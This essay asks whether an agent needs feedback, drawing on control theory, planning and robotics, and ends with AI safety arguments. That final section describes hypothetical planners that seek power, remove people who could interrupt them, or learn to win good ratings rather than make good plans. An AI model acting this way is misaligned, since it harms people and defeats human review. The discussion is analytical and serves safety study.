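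By this definition, the overnight planner is an optimizer and the thermostat is not. Demski agrees that nobody needs to worry about the goals of bottle caps, but objects that the definition also excludes much more powerful systems. A plant, for example, resembles a very complex thermostat. It has no obvious target written down inside it, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. The definition also excludes a guided missile that calculates its course from a formula instead of searching, even if it has a simple world model that tracks its target. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they begin to search.

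The objection matters more for a theory of agency than for the 2019 paper, which was defining optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push coherently towards some objective. But anyone who adopts their definition as a criterion of agency must accept that a plant is not an agent, however well it copes, while a planner that chooses among three schedules is. People who use "agent" for whatever reliably gets results will find this unacceptable, but those who use it for whatever acts on a comparison of alternatives can accept it and explain the plant's success by the long process of selection that produced it.

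### Changing what the heater does

Kenton and colleagues offer a way to test for choice without finding a search process inside the system. They start from the idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues generalize this example by defining an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects.

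A thermostat whose heater now cools the room passes this test only when considered together with its designer, and a trained policy generally fails if it no longer learns. Whether the planner passes depends on when the change happens.

Kenton and colleagues' causal models contain ordinary variables, such as the heater's output and the room's temperature. Each variable has a "mechanism", the rule by which it depends on its causes. The temperature's mechanism is the heat-loss formula together with the heater's effect, and the output's mechanism is the system's policy. To test for agency, an experimenter changes how the output affects the temperature and checks whether the policy changes in response.

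The experimenter can make the change before the system settles on a policy, and let the system know about it, or make the change afterwards. Kenton and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. Only a pre-policy intervention can show that the system is an agent, because a post-policy one gives it no chance to adapt.

Suppose the planner makes its schedule at 7 p.m. and the machine can either heat or cool. If someone reverses the machine at 6 and updates the planner's model, the planner reverses its commands and the room stays at 20 degrees, so the planner passes the test. If someone reverses the machine at 9 instead, the machine removes 20 units of heat when the plan called for adding them, and since it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at −20. The same happens if someone reverses the machine at 6 but doesn't update the planner's model.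 These failures do not count against the planner's agency, just as posting a letter to a friend who has secretly moved does not stop a person from being an agent.

Once the planner has chosen a schedule, that schedule is as fixed as a trained policy that no longer learns. The list of heater settings that runs overnight would not pass the test on its own, so the planner passes only if we include the planning stage. Including that stage is easier to justify than including the thermostat's designer, because the planner makes its own schedule and will make another tomorrow evening, whereas the designer is a separate person who may have no further contact with the thermostat.

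Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the night started at 9 p.m., it would leave out the planning, and the method would find no agent. If a model includes the room's temperature but leaves out its effect on people's comfort, the method will identify the temperature as the system's goal.

The repaired criterion also includes a check on why a system adapts. Suppose someone disconnects the heater from the room and tells the planner. No schedule is then better than any other, so the planner has no reason to change its schedule when the target changes. If the schedule changed anyway, something other than its effect on the room would have to explain the change. This check depends on what the planner predicts its actions will do, so the planner doesn't need to sense what they actually did.

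### Options without observations

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) provides a formal way to describe an agent that has options but no observations. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of ways the agent can choose to be, a set of ways its environment can be, and a function that maps each combination to the resulting world. For example, if the agent can carry an umbrella or not, and the weather can be rainy or sunny, the frame is a two-by-two table of worlds.

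| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

The agent controls a property of the world if one row guarantees it and another row rules it out. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the top row guarantees one and the bottom row rules one out. It does not control the weather, because both rows contain both kinds of weather.

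An agent observes a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. This means that for any two options a and b, it also has an option that matches a whenever the property holds and b whenever it does not. To observe rain, this agent would need an option of carrying the umbrella if it rains and leaving it at home otherwise, but the table has no such row. The agent observes only trivial properties, which hold in every possible world or in none. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes it as an agent that can act but cannot change its behaviour based on knowledge about the world.

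If the agent can see the weather before it chooses, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The agent now observes rain. It also controls more than before, because it can guarantee that it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one. The planner that is uncertain about the window is like the agent that can't see the weather. Neither 20 nor 40 units guarantees a room at 20 degrees, but if the planner could check the window first, it would have an option that does.

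Garrabrant also proved that, as long as there is at least one possible environment, an agent cannot both control and observe the same property. Otherwise, it could adopt the policy of making the property false whenever it was true. Feedback is still possible, because a thermostat affects a temperature reading before it senses it. Its action at 8 o'clock affects its reading at 9, but by 9 it can only respond to that reading.

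The frames show that having options is separate from having observations, so the idea of a blind agent is coherent. They do not show which real systems are agents, because they assume the freedom to choose among options. Someone could draw the same kind of table for a heater on a timer by treating its possible settings as options. The reason to attribute options to the planner is that it compares them, which has to be established separately.

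### Steering without search

Some systems get very good results without any obvious comparison of options. Chess engines such as Stockfish 16 and Leela Chess Zero combine a search through possible moves with a neural network that evaluates positions, as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) explains. Anian Ruoss and co-authors instead trained a network to approximate the judgements that a strong engine had reached by searching. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), this work showed that such a network can play at grandmaster level without search.

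A simple program that looks one move ahead and counts the pieces plays much worse than the grandmaster-level network, but it does compare options. If agency requires explicit search, the simple program qualifies as an agent and the network may not.

One reply is that the network might have learned to look ahead internally, in which case it would be searching. Researchers have examined this possibility in an earlier chess network, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also concerns what such a network does inside. But then we couldn't tell from the network's moves alone whether it counts as an agent, and finding out would require difficult research into its workings.

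Adlam and colleagues also reply that a lookup table with an entry for every situation would be impossibly large in any complex environment. They argue that to choose well across many situations, a system must encode how circumstances change the value of each action, for instance that rain makes walking worse, and that it then in effect has a world model. This may well be true of the chess network, but identifying a good move is not the same as working out what each move would lead to. Like the lookup table for noughts and crosses, the fixed network would not adapt if someone reversed the rules.

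That difference makes the choice criterion somewhat useful in practice. *Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about how to reach an outcome from behaviour that some process selected because it led to that outcome. People who mistake selected behaviour for predictive behaviour may expect it to carry over to new situations better than it does. A plant or a trained network can be extremely effective in the conditions that shaped it and still fail when those conditions change. Not calling such systems agents would mark this weakness, but it would also exclude some very capable ones.

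Even without complicated networks, it can be hard to say whether a system compares options. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) uses the example of a simple learning program that keeps a table of values for the actions it can take in each situation. With experience, the program comes to push its environment consistently in one direction. Skalse says it runs no internal optimization algorithm, but such a program typically picks the action with the highest value in its table, which one could call a very simple comparison of options.

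### Search without agency

The opposite problem is that some programs search without being agents in any rich sense. Skalse's examples include software that solves linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem. A trader might use similar software to work out which combination of goods to fit in a backpack for the most profit. With 50 items there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, so the software selects from far more options than the overnight planner does. But it only outputs a list and has no tendency to push the world in any direction.

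In a comment on Skalse's post, Hubinger proposed reserving "agent" for an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. By this definition, the overnight planner is an agent because it searches over its own heater settings, but the backpack program is not, because the trader does the packing.

This definition still admits some very simple devices, such as a thermostat that predicts the room's temperature in ten minutes with the heating on and with it off, then picks the setting whose predicted temperature is closer to the target. In a room at 18 degrees with a target of 20, it might predict 19 with the heating on and 17 with it off, so it turns the heating on. It has a small world model, evaluates its two possible actions and performs the better one. But it would behave almost exactly like an ordinary thermostat, and few people who deny that an ordinary thermostat is an agent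 would call this one an agent just because it makes two predictions.

One could require a larger choice. Yudkowsky's measure can be expressed in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Picking the better of two actions counts as one bit and picking the best of three schedules as about 1.6, so the overnight planner would barely count as more of an agent than the predicting thermostat. A planner that could set the heater to any of ten levels in each of eight hours would have 100 million possible schedules, and picking the best would count as about 27 bits. As with flexibility, someone would have to decide how much is enough. A large choice is not sufficient either, since choosing the best way to fill the backpack counts as 50 bits.

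The backpack program is not an agent because it does not act on what it finds. If someone connected it to a machine that packed the goods, it would be choosing its own actions, even if the machine had no sensors to check the result. The choice criterion therefore requires that a system's choices affect the world, but does not require that the system receive feedback.

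## How well a plan can work without sensing

The choice criterion counts a planner as an agent even if it never finds out what its actions did. A supporter of the feedback criterion can reply that such a planner would rarely achieve anything. Powers's equations imply that fixed commands cannot give constant results when unforeseen disturbances vary, so blind plans should fail wherever the world is hard to predict. They often do, but they work surprisingly well in some unpredictable conditions.

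### Worlds without surprises

Sensing helps only if it supplies information that a system could not have worked out beforehand. Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) give a short argument for this in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*. Suppose that a robot knows the present state of the world and has a correct model of it, and that the world is deterministic, so each action in each state has exactly one result. The robot can then calculate the next state, so sensing it adds nothing. The same is true of every later state in the task. At least one optimal policy therefore senses only at the start, and if every reading carries a penalty, however small, all optimal policies do.

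Krishna and colleagues checked this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a grid of 11 by 11 squares, divided into four rooms. In the deterministic version, the robot lost nothing by looking only once. When they replaced some of its chosen moves with random ones, it lost more by looking rarely, and the loss grew with the share of random moves. Errors in the robot's model had much the same effect, even when the grid was deterministic. For example, if a route takes ten moves and each goes wrong one time in twenty, a robot that doesn't look along the way completes the route as planned with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A robot that looks after every move can correct its course, so it nearly always arrives, though a little later.

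A policy can also sense only some of the time. Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, point out that when sensing carries a penalty, it can be better to take several actions without sensing and then sense again. Their program learns when sensing is worth the penalty.

### What noise does to a fixed plan

Suppose a controller has to keep a cart at position 0 on a track. The cart's position changes at each step according to the rule

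x′ = ax + u + w

where x is the position now, x′ is the position at the next step, u is the push that the controller chooses, and w is a random shock. The shocks are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical shock moves the cart by about one unit.

The number a describes the track. If a is 1, the track is flat and the cart stays wherever a shock leaves it. If a is 0.5, the track is like a valley, and the cart rolls halfway back to 0 at each step. If a is 1.1, the track is like a ridge, and the cart's distance from 0 grows by a tenth at each step.

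The cart starts at exactly 0. Since the shocks are equally likely to go either way, the best fixed plan is never to push. At each step, the track multiplies the existing variance v by a², and the new shock adds 1:

v′ = a²v + 1

A controller that senses the position before each step can set u = −ax. This cancels everything except the newest shock, so the variance is always 1.

| Track | Variance after 20 steps, fixed plan | Variance after 40 steps, fixed plan | Variance with sensing before each step |
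|---|---|---|---|
| Valley (a = 0.5) | about 1.33 | about 1.33 | 1 |
| Flat (a = 1) | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Ridge (a = 1.1) | about 211 | about 9,750 | 1 |

The feedback view is clearly right on the ridge, where the fixed plan's typical error is about 15 units after 20 steps and 99 after 40. In the valley, its typical error is only about 1.15 units, compared with 1 for the controller that senses, because the cart keeps rolling back towards 0 and the effects of old shocks soon fade. A stable environment can therefore keep a fixed plan's error nearly as low as a sensing controller's, even though the shocks are completely unpredictable.

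In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the total advantage of feedback over the best fixed plan grows in proportion to the length of the run. Their result covers the standard version of this problem, in which the controller is penalized for squared errors and effort, and its actions don't affect how well its sensors work. For the cart in the valley, the fixed plan has a third of a unit more squared error per step than feedback does, or about 33 units more after a hundred steps.

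The result changes if the quality of a reading depends on the controller's own actions. A driver, for example, finds out how slippery a road is by braking. In the model that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study, a controller that does nothing gets a reading that is pure noise. They prove three results for one-dimensional systems that are stable by themselves, like the cart in the valley:

- If the information is weak enough, no policy can beat the best fixed plan by more than a constant total amount, however long the run.
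- If the information is strong enough, even a controller that simply treats its best estimate as the truth gains an advantage that keeps growing.
- In part of the range between, that simple controller gains only a constant amount, because once it estimates that it is near the target it hardly acts, and so learns little. A controller that occasionally acts just to get a better reading gains an advantage that keeps growing.

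A system can thus have a feedback loop and get almost no benefit from it.

When the noise is small, a plan can supply most of what a good policy needs. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a controller that plans as if there were no noise, corrects deviations in proportion to their size, and replans if they become large. Its shortfall from the best possible policy is on the order of the fourth power of the noise level, so halving the noise cuts the shortfall to roughly a sixteenth. The controller does use feedback, but only to make small adjustments to a plan calculated without it.

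### Sensing the cause or the error

Conant and Ashby thought less of feedback for a different reason. They called it error-controlled regulation and contrasted it with cause-controlled regulation, or feedforward.

A cow keeps warm both by responding after its blood cools and by responding before it does. In the first case, an error-controlled reflex, a centre in the brain detects the cooler blood and makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood has cooled. According to Conant and Ashby, the error-controlled reflex normally serves only as a reserve.

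They also argued more generally that an error-controlled regulator cannot keep the outcome perfectly constant. It gets information about disturbances only through their effects on the outcome, so if the outcome never varied, the regulator would have nothing to respond to. A cause-controlled regulator does not have this limit.

A controller that measured each shock to the cart just before it struck could push equally hard the other way. The cart would never move, so the variance would be 0 instead of 1, and the controller would never need to sense the cart's position. If its sensor detected only 90% of each shock, however, the remaining errors would accumulate, and after 20 steps the variance would be about 0.013 in the valley, 0.2 on the flat track and 2.1 on the ridge. Ordinary feedback would do better on the ridge, so it is worth keeping as a backup.

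Conant and Ashby's argument shows that feedback is not always the best method, but it supports feedforward much more than blind planning, because a cause-controlled regulator keeps sensing throughout the run. The cow's skin detects the cold air when it arrives, whereas a blind planner would have to predict it before starting.

Conant and Ashby believed that higher organisms had evolved to make increasing use of information about causes. If they were right, the feedback criterion has an awkward consequence, because the more advanced kind of regulation would fail its test for agency when used alone.

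### Plans that work in every case

A blind planner can sometimes find actions that succeed whatever the facts are, so it doesn't always need to predict what will happen. AI researchers call this conformant planning. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, give the example of an instrument that may or may not be sterile. Checking it may be difficult, but sterilizing it is easy and makes the check unnecessary. A doctor who can't tell which of several diseases a patient has might likewise look for a combination of drugs that treats all of them without a harmful interaction. Cimatti and Roveri (2000) recommend such plans where gathering information along the way would be too expensive or impossible, and trace the problem back to Michie's "Blind Robot" of 1974.

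The standard puzzle is the "bomb in the toilet", which McDermott described in 1987. A robot has two packages that look the same, one of which contains a bomb. Putting the bomb in the toilet disarms it, so the robot can put both packages in without knowing which is dangerous. Goldman and Boddy (1996), in *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, contrast this with a version in which only one package fits but the robot has a bomb detector. No fixed plan is certain to work in that version, so the robot has to find the bomb before choosing a package.

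Smith and Weld's program solves the first puzzle by considering each possible world separately. The bomb is in package 1 in one world and package 2 in the other, and putting the package with the bomb in the toilet achieves the goal. The robot doesn't know which world it is in, so it must take the same actions in both, and the program checks every action for side effects in every world. In this puzzle, wetting the harmless package does no damage, so the robot can put both packages in the toilet. If each package clogs the toilet, putting the harmless one in first leaves nowhere to put the bomb, so no plan works in both worlds.

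Conformant planning shows that a planner that can't sense can succeed without knowing the state of the world, as long as it knows the possible states. This can be demanding, since ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 possible states. The planner also needs actions that do no harm when they are unnecessary. For example, a doctor can't treat every possible disease at once if the drugs interact.

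### Orienting a part by tilting a tray

Some actions reduce uncertainty by themselves. Goldman and Boddy mention a robot that knows only that an obstacle is between 1 and 5 metres away. If the robot moves 5 metres towards the obstacle, it will end up against it wherever it started, and it can work this out without measuring anything.

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, used this idea to turn a part to a known orientation, a common task in factories. They dropped the part into a tray at random and had a robot arm tilt the tray. With each tilt, the part slid into a wall, along a wall or into a corner. Their planner used a simple model of sliding to find a series of tilts that would leave the part in the same orientation wherever it began. They reported that the resulting programs sometimes worked.

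LaValle (2020), in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, describes the best-known case, in which tilting reduces uncertainty about the position of an L-shaped Allen key, and notes that this is surprising because one would expect uncertainty only to grow without sensors. It shrinks because several starting positions lead to the same corner. The walls play the same role here as the valley in the cart example. Erdmann and Mason described such plans as replacing enquiries about the environment with mechanical decisions. The robot's actions never vary, but the same tilt moves the part differently depending on where it is.

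In *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov, Mason and colleagues (2019) used simulation to test how much the planning contributed. They replaced the planned tilts with 43 random sequences of 50 tilts and tried each from 10,000 random starting positions. With 29 of the sequences, the key always ended in the same place, although they measured its position and angle coarsely, dividing the tray's length, its width and the full range of angles into quarters. The quickest random sequence took eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's plan. When they extended it to 50 tilts, the same sequence also oriented 10 of 15 triangular parts.

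The tray shows that acting without sensing can be effective in an uncertain world, but it is weaker evidence that planning without sensing is. A machine that tilts the tray at random, without comparing options, also often succeeds. Planning shortened the process and let Erdmann and Mason predict the result.

Both methods also depend on the tray. When Mannam and colleagues made the friction slightly uneven, the quickest sequence worked on 10 of 13 simulated trays. With more uneven friction, it worked on none of seven within 50 tilts. They also ran one random sequence 500 times on a real tray. The range of possible positions tended to narrow, but the results were noisy, and repeated sliding wore down the metal and changed its friction.

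### Robots that move without sensing

A reinforcement learning program improves through trial and reward, usually by learning a policy that responds to the state of the world. In *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) had programs learn a fixed sequence of actions instead. The program runs a draft of the sequence, estimates how a small change to each action would affect everything that follows, adjusts all the actions slightly, and tries again. It observes the results during training, but carries out the finished sequence without sensing. This makes learning simpler, because the program needs only one action for each moment rather than one for every state it might encounter.

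One task was to swing a simulated pendulum up from hanging to upright. With no disturbances, a fixed sequence of actions can do this perfectly. Eberhard and colleagues also tested programs whose model of the pendulum was wrong. A program that tested sequences only in the model was reliable only if the model was exact, whereas one that tried each sequence on the simulated pendulum itself, and used the model only to decide how to improve it, tolerated considerable errors in the model. The overnight planner is more like the first program, since it cannot test its schedule in the real room beforehand.

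The next tests used two harder simulations, a four-legged "Ant" and a two-legged "HalfCheetah", whose starting positions varied slightly. Over runs of 100 steps, the fixed sequences did about as well as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns to respond to the state. In both simulations, the small differences at the start did not grow enough to ruin the plan.

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler plan, in which each joint swings back and forth in a regular wave tuned by a search program. The waves don't depend on sensing, so a computer can calculate every joint position in advance. On five simulated walking and swimming tasks, this plan did about as well as one established learning method and better than another, but it did not match the best performance of SAC, also a learning method.

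They also tuned the waves and trained SAC in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, then transferred both to the real robot.

| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, which senses joint positions and speeds | 0.81 metres per second | 0.04 metres per second |
| Fixed waves | 0.55 metres per second | 0.36 metres per second |

The fixed waves gave the fastest walk on record for this robot. SAC did badly because it had learned jerky, rapidly changing commands that worked only in simulation. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for the real world, such as varying the simulation during training, so the comparison is not evidence that walking robots are better off without feedback. It does show that a system with feedback can do worse than one without it when it has learned the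 wrong responses.

In further simulations, SAC's performance fell sharply when one sensor gave false readings, while the fixed waves performed as before. The sensor was not important, since a version of SAC trained with noise on it learned to ignore it. But the fixed waves also did worse when random pushes struck the robots about 50 times per run, because they could not respond to the pushes.

The fixed waves were also not completely open-loop. A small controller compared each joint's actual position with its commanded position and adjusted the force accordingly, although the gait itself did not respond to the robot's surroundings. Krishna and colleagues note that robots often combine high-level commands with low-level feedback in this way.

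One study measured how much performance on seven simulated robot tasks fell as the robot looked less often. For most tasks, looking every five steps worked as well as looking every step. A single look at the start was almost enough for three tabletop tasks: fitting a nut over a peg, putting a coffee pod in a machine and threading a needle. Performance got steadily worse with fewer looks when the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, spin a wheel or push a T-shaped block into position. Better-trained robots also depended less on sensing.

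Like most robot benchmarks, these tasks were deterministic, and they included no outside disturbances. They were therefore close to the conditions in which theory predicts that a plan carried out without sensing will do well. The losses came from the robots' imperfect models of complicated movements, not from chance. Threading a real needle would be a much harder test.

### Language models that plan before they look

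A language model can also plan without observing. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for a model to answer questions with tools such as a search engine. In the established method, ReAct, the model uses tools in a loop. In ReWOO, the model writes out all its tool calls before it sees any results, using placeholders where one call depends on another. To find the age of a film's director, for example, it might plan to search for the director, store the result as E1, and then search for the age of E1. Other software runs the calls, and a final call to a model uses the results to write an answer.

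Planning in advance greatly reduces how much text a model must read, because a model in a loop rereads everything so far at every step. Suppose the instructions and question take up 1,000 tokens (small pieces of text) and each step adds 200. Over 20 steps, the model in the loop reads about 58,000 tokens, while ReWOO, which plans in advance, needs about 6,000.

Across six public sets of questions, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, ReWOO scored 42.4% and ReAct scored 40.8%. When Xu and colleagues made every tool report that it had found no evidence, ReAct's score fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%.

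An examination of 100 failures of each method found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. When one tool failed, ReAct often alternated between it and another until it reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. ReAct exceeded this limit in 18 of its failures, and ReWOO never did. ReWOO's weakness was that its plans depended on searches returning the needed information. For example, a plan might call for extracting a person's age from an encyclopedia article that turned out not to give it.

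This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-3.5, and much of ReAct's disadvantage arose because that model lost track of long texts and soon filled its context window. Current models can handle far longer tasks, and developers now mostly run them in a loop. The tools were also of doubtful value, since on one set of trivia questions the model scored 80.6% without them, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct. The results show that reading its observations can make a weak model do worse, but not how well a strong model could plan without them. Looking things up is also an easy case for a blind planner because the encyclopedia, unlike the cart, stays the same while the plan runs.

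### Where blind plans break down

The need for sensing is clearest in unstable systems. Eberhard and colleagues point out that a fixed sequence can swing a pendulum up but can't normally keep it balanced there, because the slightest error grows, as it does for the cart on the ridge. Vibrational control is the one exception. Shaking the pivot rapidly enough in a fixed pattern, with no sensor, makes the upright position stable, so the pendulum returns to it after a small disturbance. A planner without sensors can therefore sometimes succeed in an unstable environment by first making it stable.

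When a planner knows too little about its surroundings, a blind plan has to cover every possibility. Xu and colleagues describe a simulated household task in which a robot in an unfamiliar room has to find a vase and put it in a safe. The room has five drawers, twelve shelves and four cabinets. If the vase is equally likely to be in any of those 21 places, a blind plan has to search them all, while a robot that can stop when it finds the vase searches 11 on average. The blind plan still works, but it quickly gets longer if the robot has to find several things, or if each discovery determines where to look next.

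An opponent can disrupt a plan more than noise or ignorance can, because an opponent can choose the most damaging moves. Eberhard and colleagues give the example of Go, in which a player must constantly respond to the other side. A person who had to submit a whole game's moves in advance would almost certainly lose to any competent player. But losing would not rule out that an agent chose those moves. A supporter of the feedback criterion could answer that the person is an agent because of everything else they do, nearly all of which involves feedback.

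## Whether a planner that never senses can be dangerous

A plan fixed in advance for running a factory or curing a disease could do great harm, though one for playing Go could not. Some AI safety researchers hold that the danger of advanced AI comes from its search for effective plans, whether or not the system ever senses anything. If they are right, the feedback criterion is a poor guide to which systems to worry about.

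### The space of plans

Raemon, a LessWrong writer, set out this argument in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on conversations with John Wentworth. It imagines asking an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. The argument has five steps:

1. List all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.
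2. Most plans fail, so the workable ones are a tiny part of the list.
3. Most workable plans involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard project.
4. Most ways of acquiring power conflict with human values. These values are complicated, so it takes much more information to specify a plan that respects them than to specify one that simply pursues a goal efficiently.
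5. A search that looks only for plans likely to work will therefore probably return a harmful one.

The first four steps describe only a list. They do not mention an agent that chooses or acts, let alone one with sensors.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a plan is acceptable only if it gets 20 yes-or-no details right, such as whether patients consent, and that none of these details affects whether the plan works. If each detail is equally likely to be right or wrong, only about one workable plan in a million (2²⁰) is acceptable.

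But a real system does not pick workable plans at random. One that learned from medical journals would probably start with plans like those doctors make, which get most of the details right. The argument is stronger for a system that searches widely and keeps whichever plan scores best. It does not apply to the overnight planner, which has only three heating schedules to choose from, none of which involves acquiring anything.

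### Yudkowsky's time machine

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a similar question in an online chat moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo asked about a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied by asking how it would select the plans. He argued that if an AI system designs microscopic machines, having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email is no safer than letting the system send them to a laboratory itself.

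Yudkowsky also described a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind, but it is dangerous because some outputs that would lead to more paperclips would also kill its operators.

This example shows that danger does not require a mind, but it is less useful for judging planners that never sense, because the time machine selects its outputs by their actual results and so has better information than any sensor could provide. A real planner without sensors has only its model, and a plan that would be deadly in the model may fail in the world.

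Ngo then proposed a planner that solves problems about imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be somewhat safer, but said that the same planner would become dangerous if someone gave it a description of the real world. Soares expected some readers to object that such a planner only describes plans, whereas a dangerous system carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought it was small, since one line of code could connect the planner's output to the world.

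Yudkowsky did give the feedback loop some weight. He said that an AI system that did science using only observations its own actions had not influenced would be more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran experiments. Such a system is not in a closed loop as the feedback criterion defines one. But he knew of no way to use that scientific ability alone to protect the world from other AI systems.

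### Bostrom on tool AI

People hoped to get plans without an agent before this debate began. According to *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" for a system that does not act autonomously. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route and shows it to the user but does not drive the car.

In his discussion of tool AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that one way a powerful search could go wrong is by finding a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. He described an evolutionary search that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual parts. The search produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

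Second, a sophisticated program might plan the search itself. It could decide which areas to explore first and how to use its computing power, and might then come up with a plan to acquire more computers and remove people who could interrupt it.

The oscillator example supports the first worry, but the search that produced it tested candidate circuits on real hardware, which is how it came to exploit the nearby computers. A planner whose model left those computers out would not have found that solution. The second worry applies only to a program that can affect the world before it finishes searching. A planner that can only calculate until it outputs a schedule cannot do this, although its schedule might still include acquiring computers.

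### Ngo's list of tasks

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess and probably failed for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede it for the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, so its structure cannot explain why it would hold for cancer but not for chess.

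One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas founding a company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Another commenter argued that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe every legal move and confine the search to them. A person who had to beat a grandmaster without such limits would get a copy of Stockfish. A third commenter imagined an oracle that first advised asking the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, to hint at a secret affair, and then coming back for another plan. The commenter noted that a list of replies to every move would be too long to hand over, so the oracle would need updates on the game.

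Ngo replied that a highly intelligent and agentic system would probably misbehave on almost any task, so such examples reveal little about any particular task. He asked how agentic the first AI system able to do each task would be. Evolution selected people for surviving and competing, not for science, so an AI system might surpass them at science while remaining much worse at seizing power. The reply is strong because it makes the danger depend on which systems people build, and we cannot learn that from the list of plans.

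### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

AI has since completed one of the tasks on Ngo's list. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

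In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI system asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. This did not happen, which supports Ngo's guess that an AI system could prove the hypothesis without being dangerously agentic.

We can infer much less from the result about curing cancer, since a proof involves no patients, laboratories or money. The result is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view in 2021 that someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic. He still took the proof as a warning, and argued that the methods should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

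The proof was also produced with feedback. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. An earlier partial result came from repeated attempts too, with a coordinating program and sixty launches, according to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*. The work involved a great deal of feedback and still did no obvious harm, which suggests that a task's isolation from the world may matter more for safety than the absence of feedback.

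### Inspecting a plan before carrying it out

Another reply to the argument from the space of plans is that people can read a plan and refuse to carry it out. This is easier with a blind planner than with a system that uses feedback, because the plan is complete before anyone acts on it and a reviewer has only one sequence of actions to check. A system whose actions depended on ten yes-or-no observations could have 1,024 possible sequences.

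Inspecting the plans before carrying them out would catch the worst ones. *Tools versus agents* imagines a superintelligent tool that returns a long list of solutions, nearly all of which would kill or lobotomize people. The list may not include any good solutions. The post argues that the list is still useful, because it shows people that the tool has misunderstood them and lets them correct it before anyone gets hurt.

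Bad plans that look good are harder to catch. Suppose one workable plan in a thousand is good, and reviewers approve every good plan but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand workable plans, they approve the good one and about ten bad ones, so an approved plan has only about a 9% chance of being good. To raise this to 50%, they could approve no more than one of the 999 bad plans.

Training could increase the share of good plans, but reviewers would have to judge the plans used in training too. Ngo anticipated the objection that a system trained on people's ratings might learn to make plans that get good ratings instead of plans that are good. Raemon's dialogue raises the same concern about an oracle trained to produce only reasonable-seeming plans.

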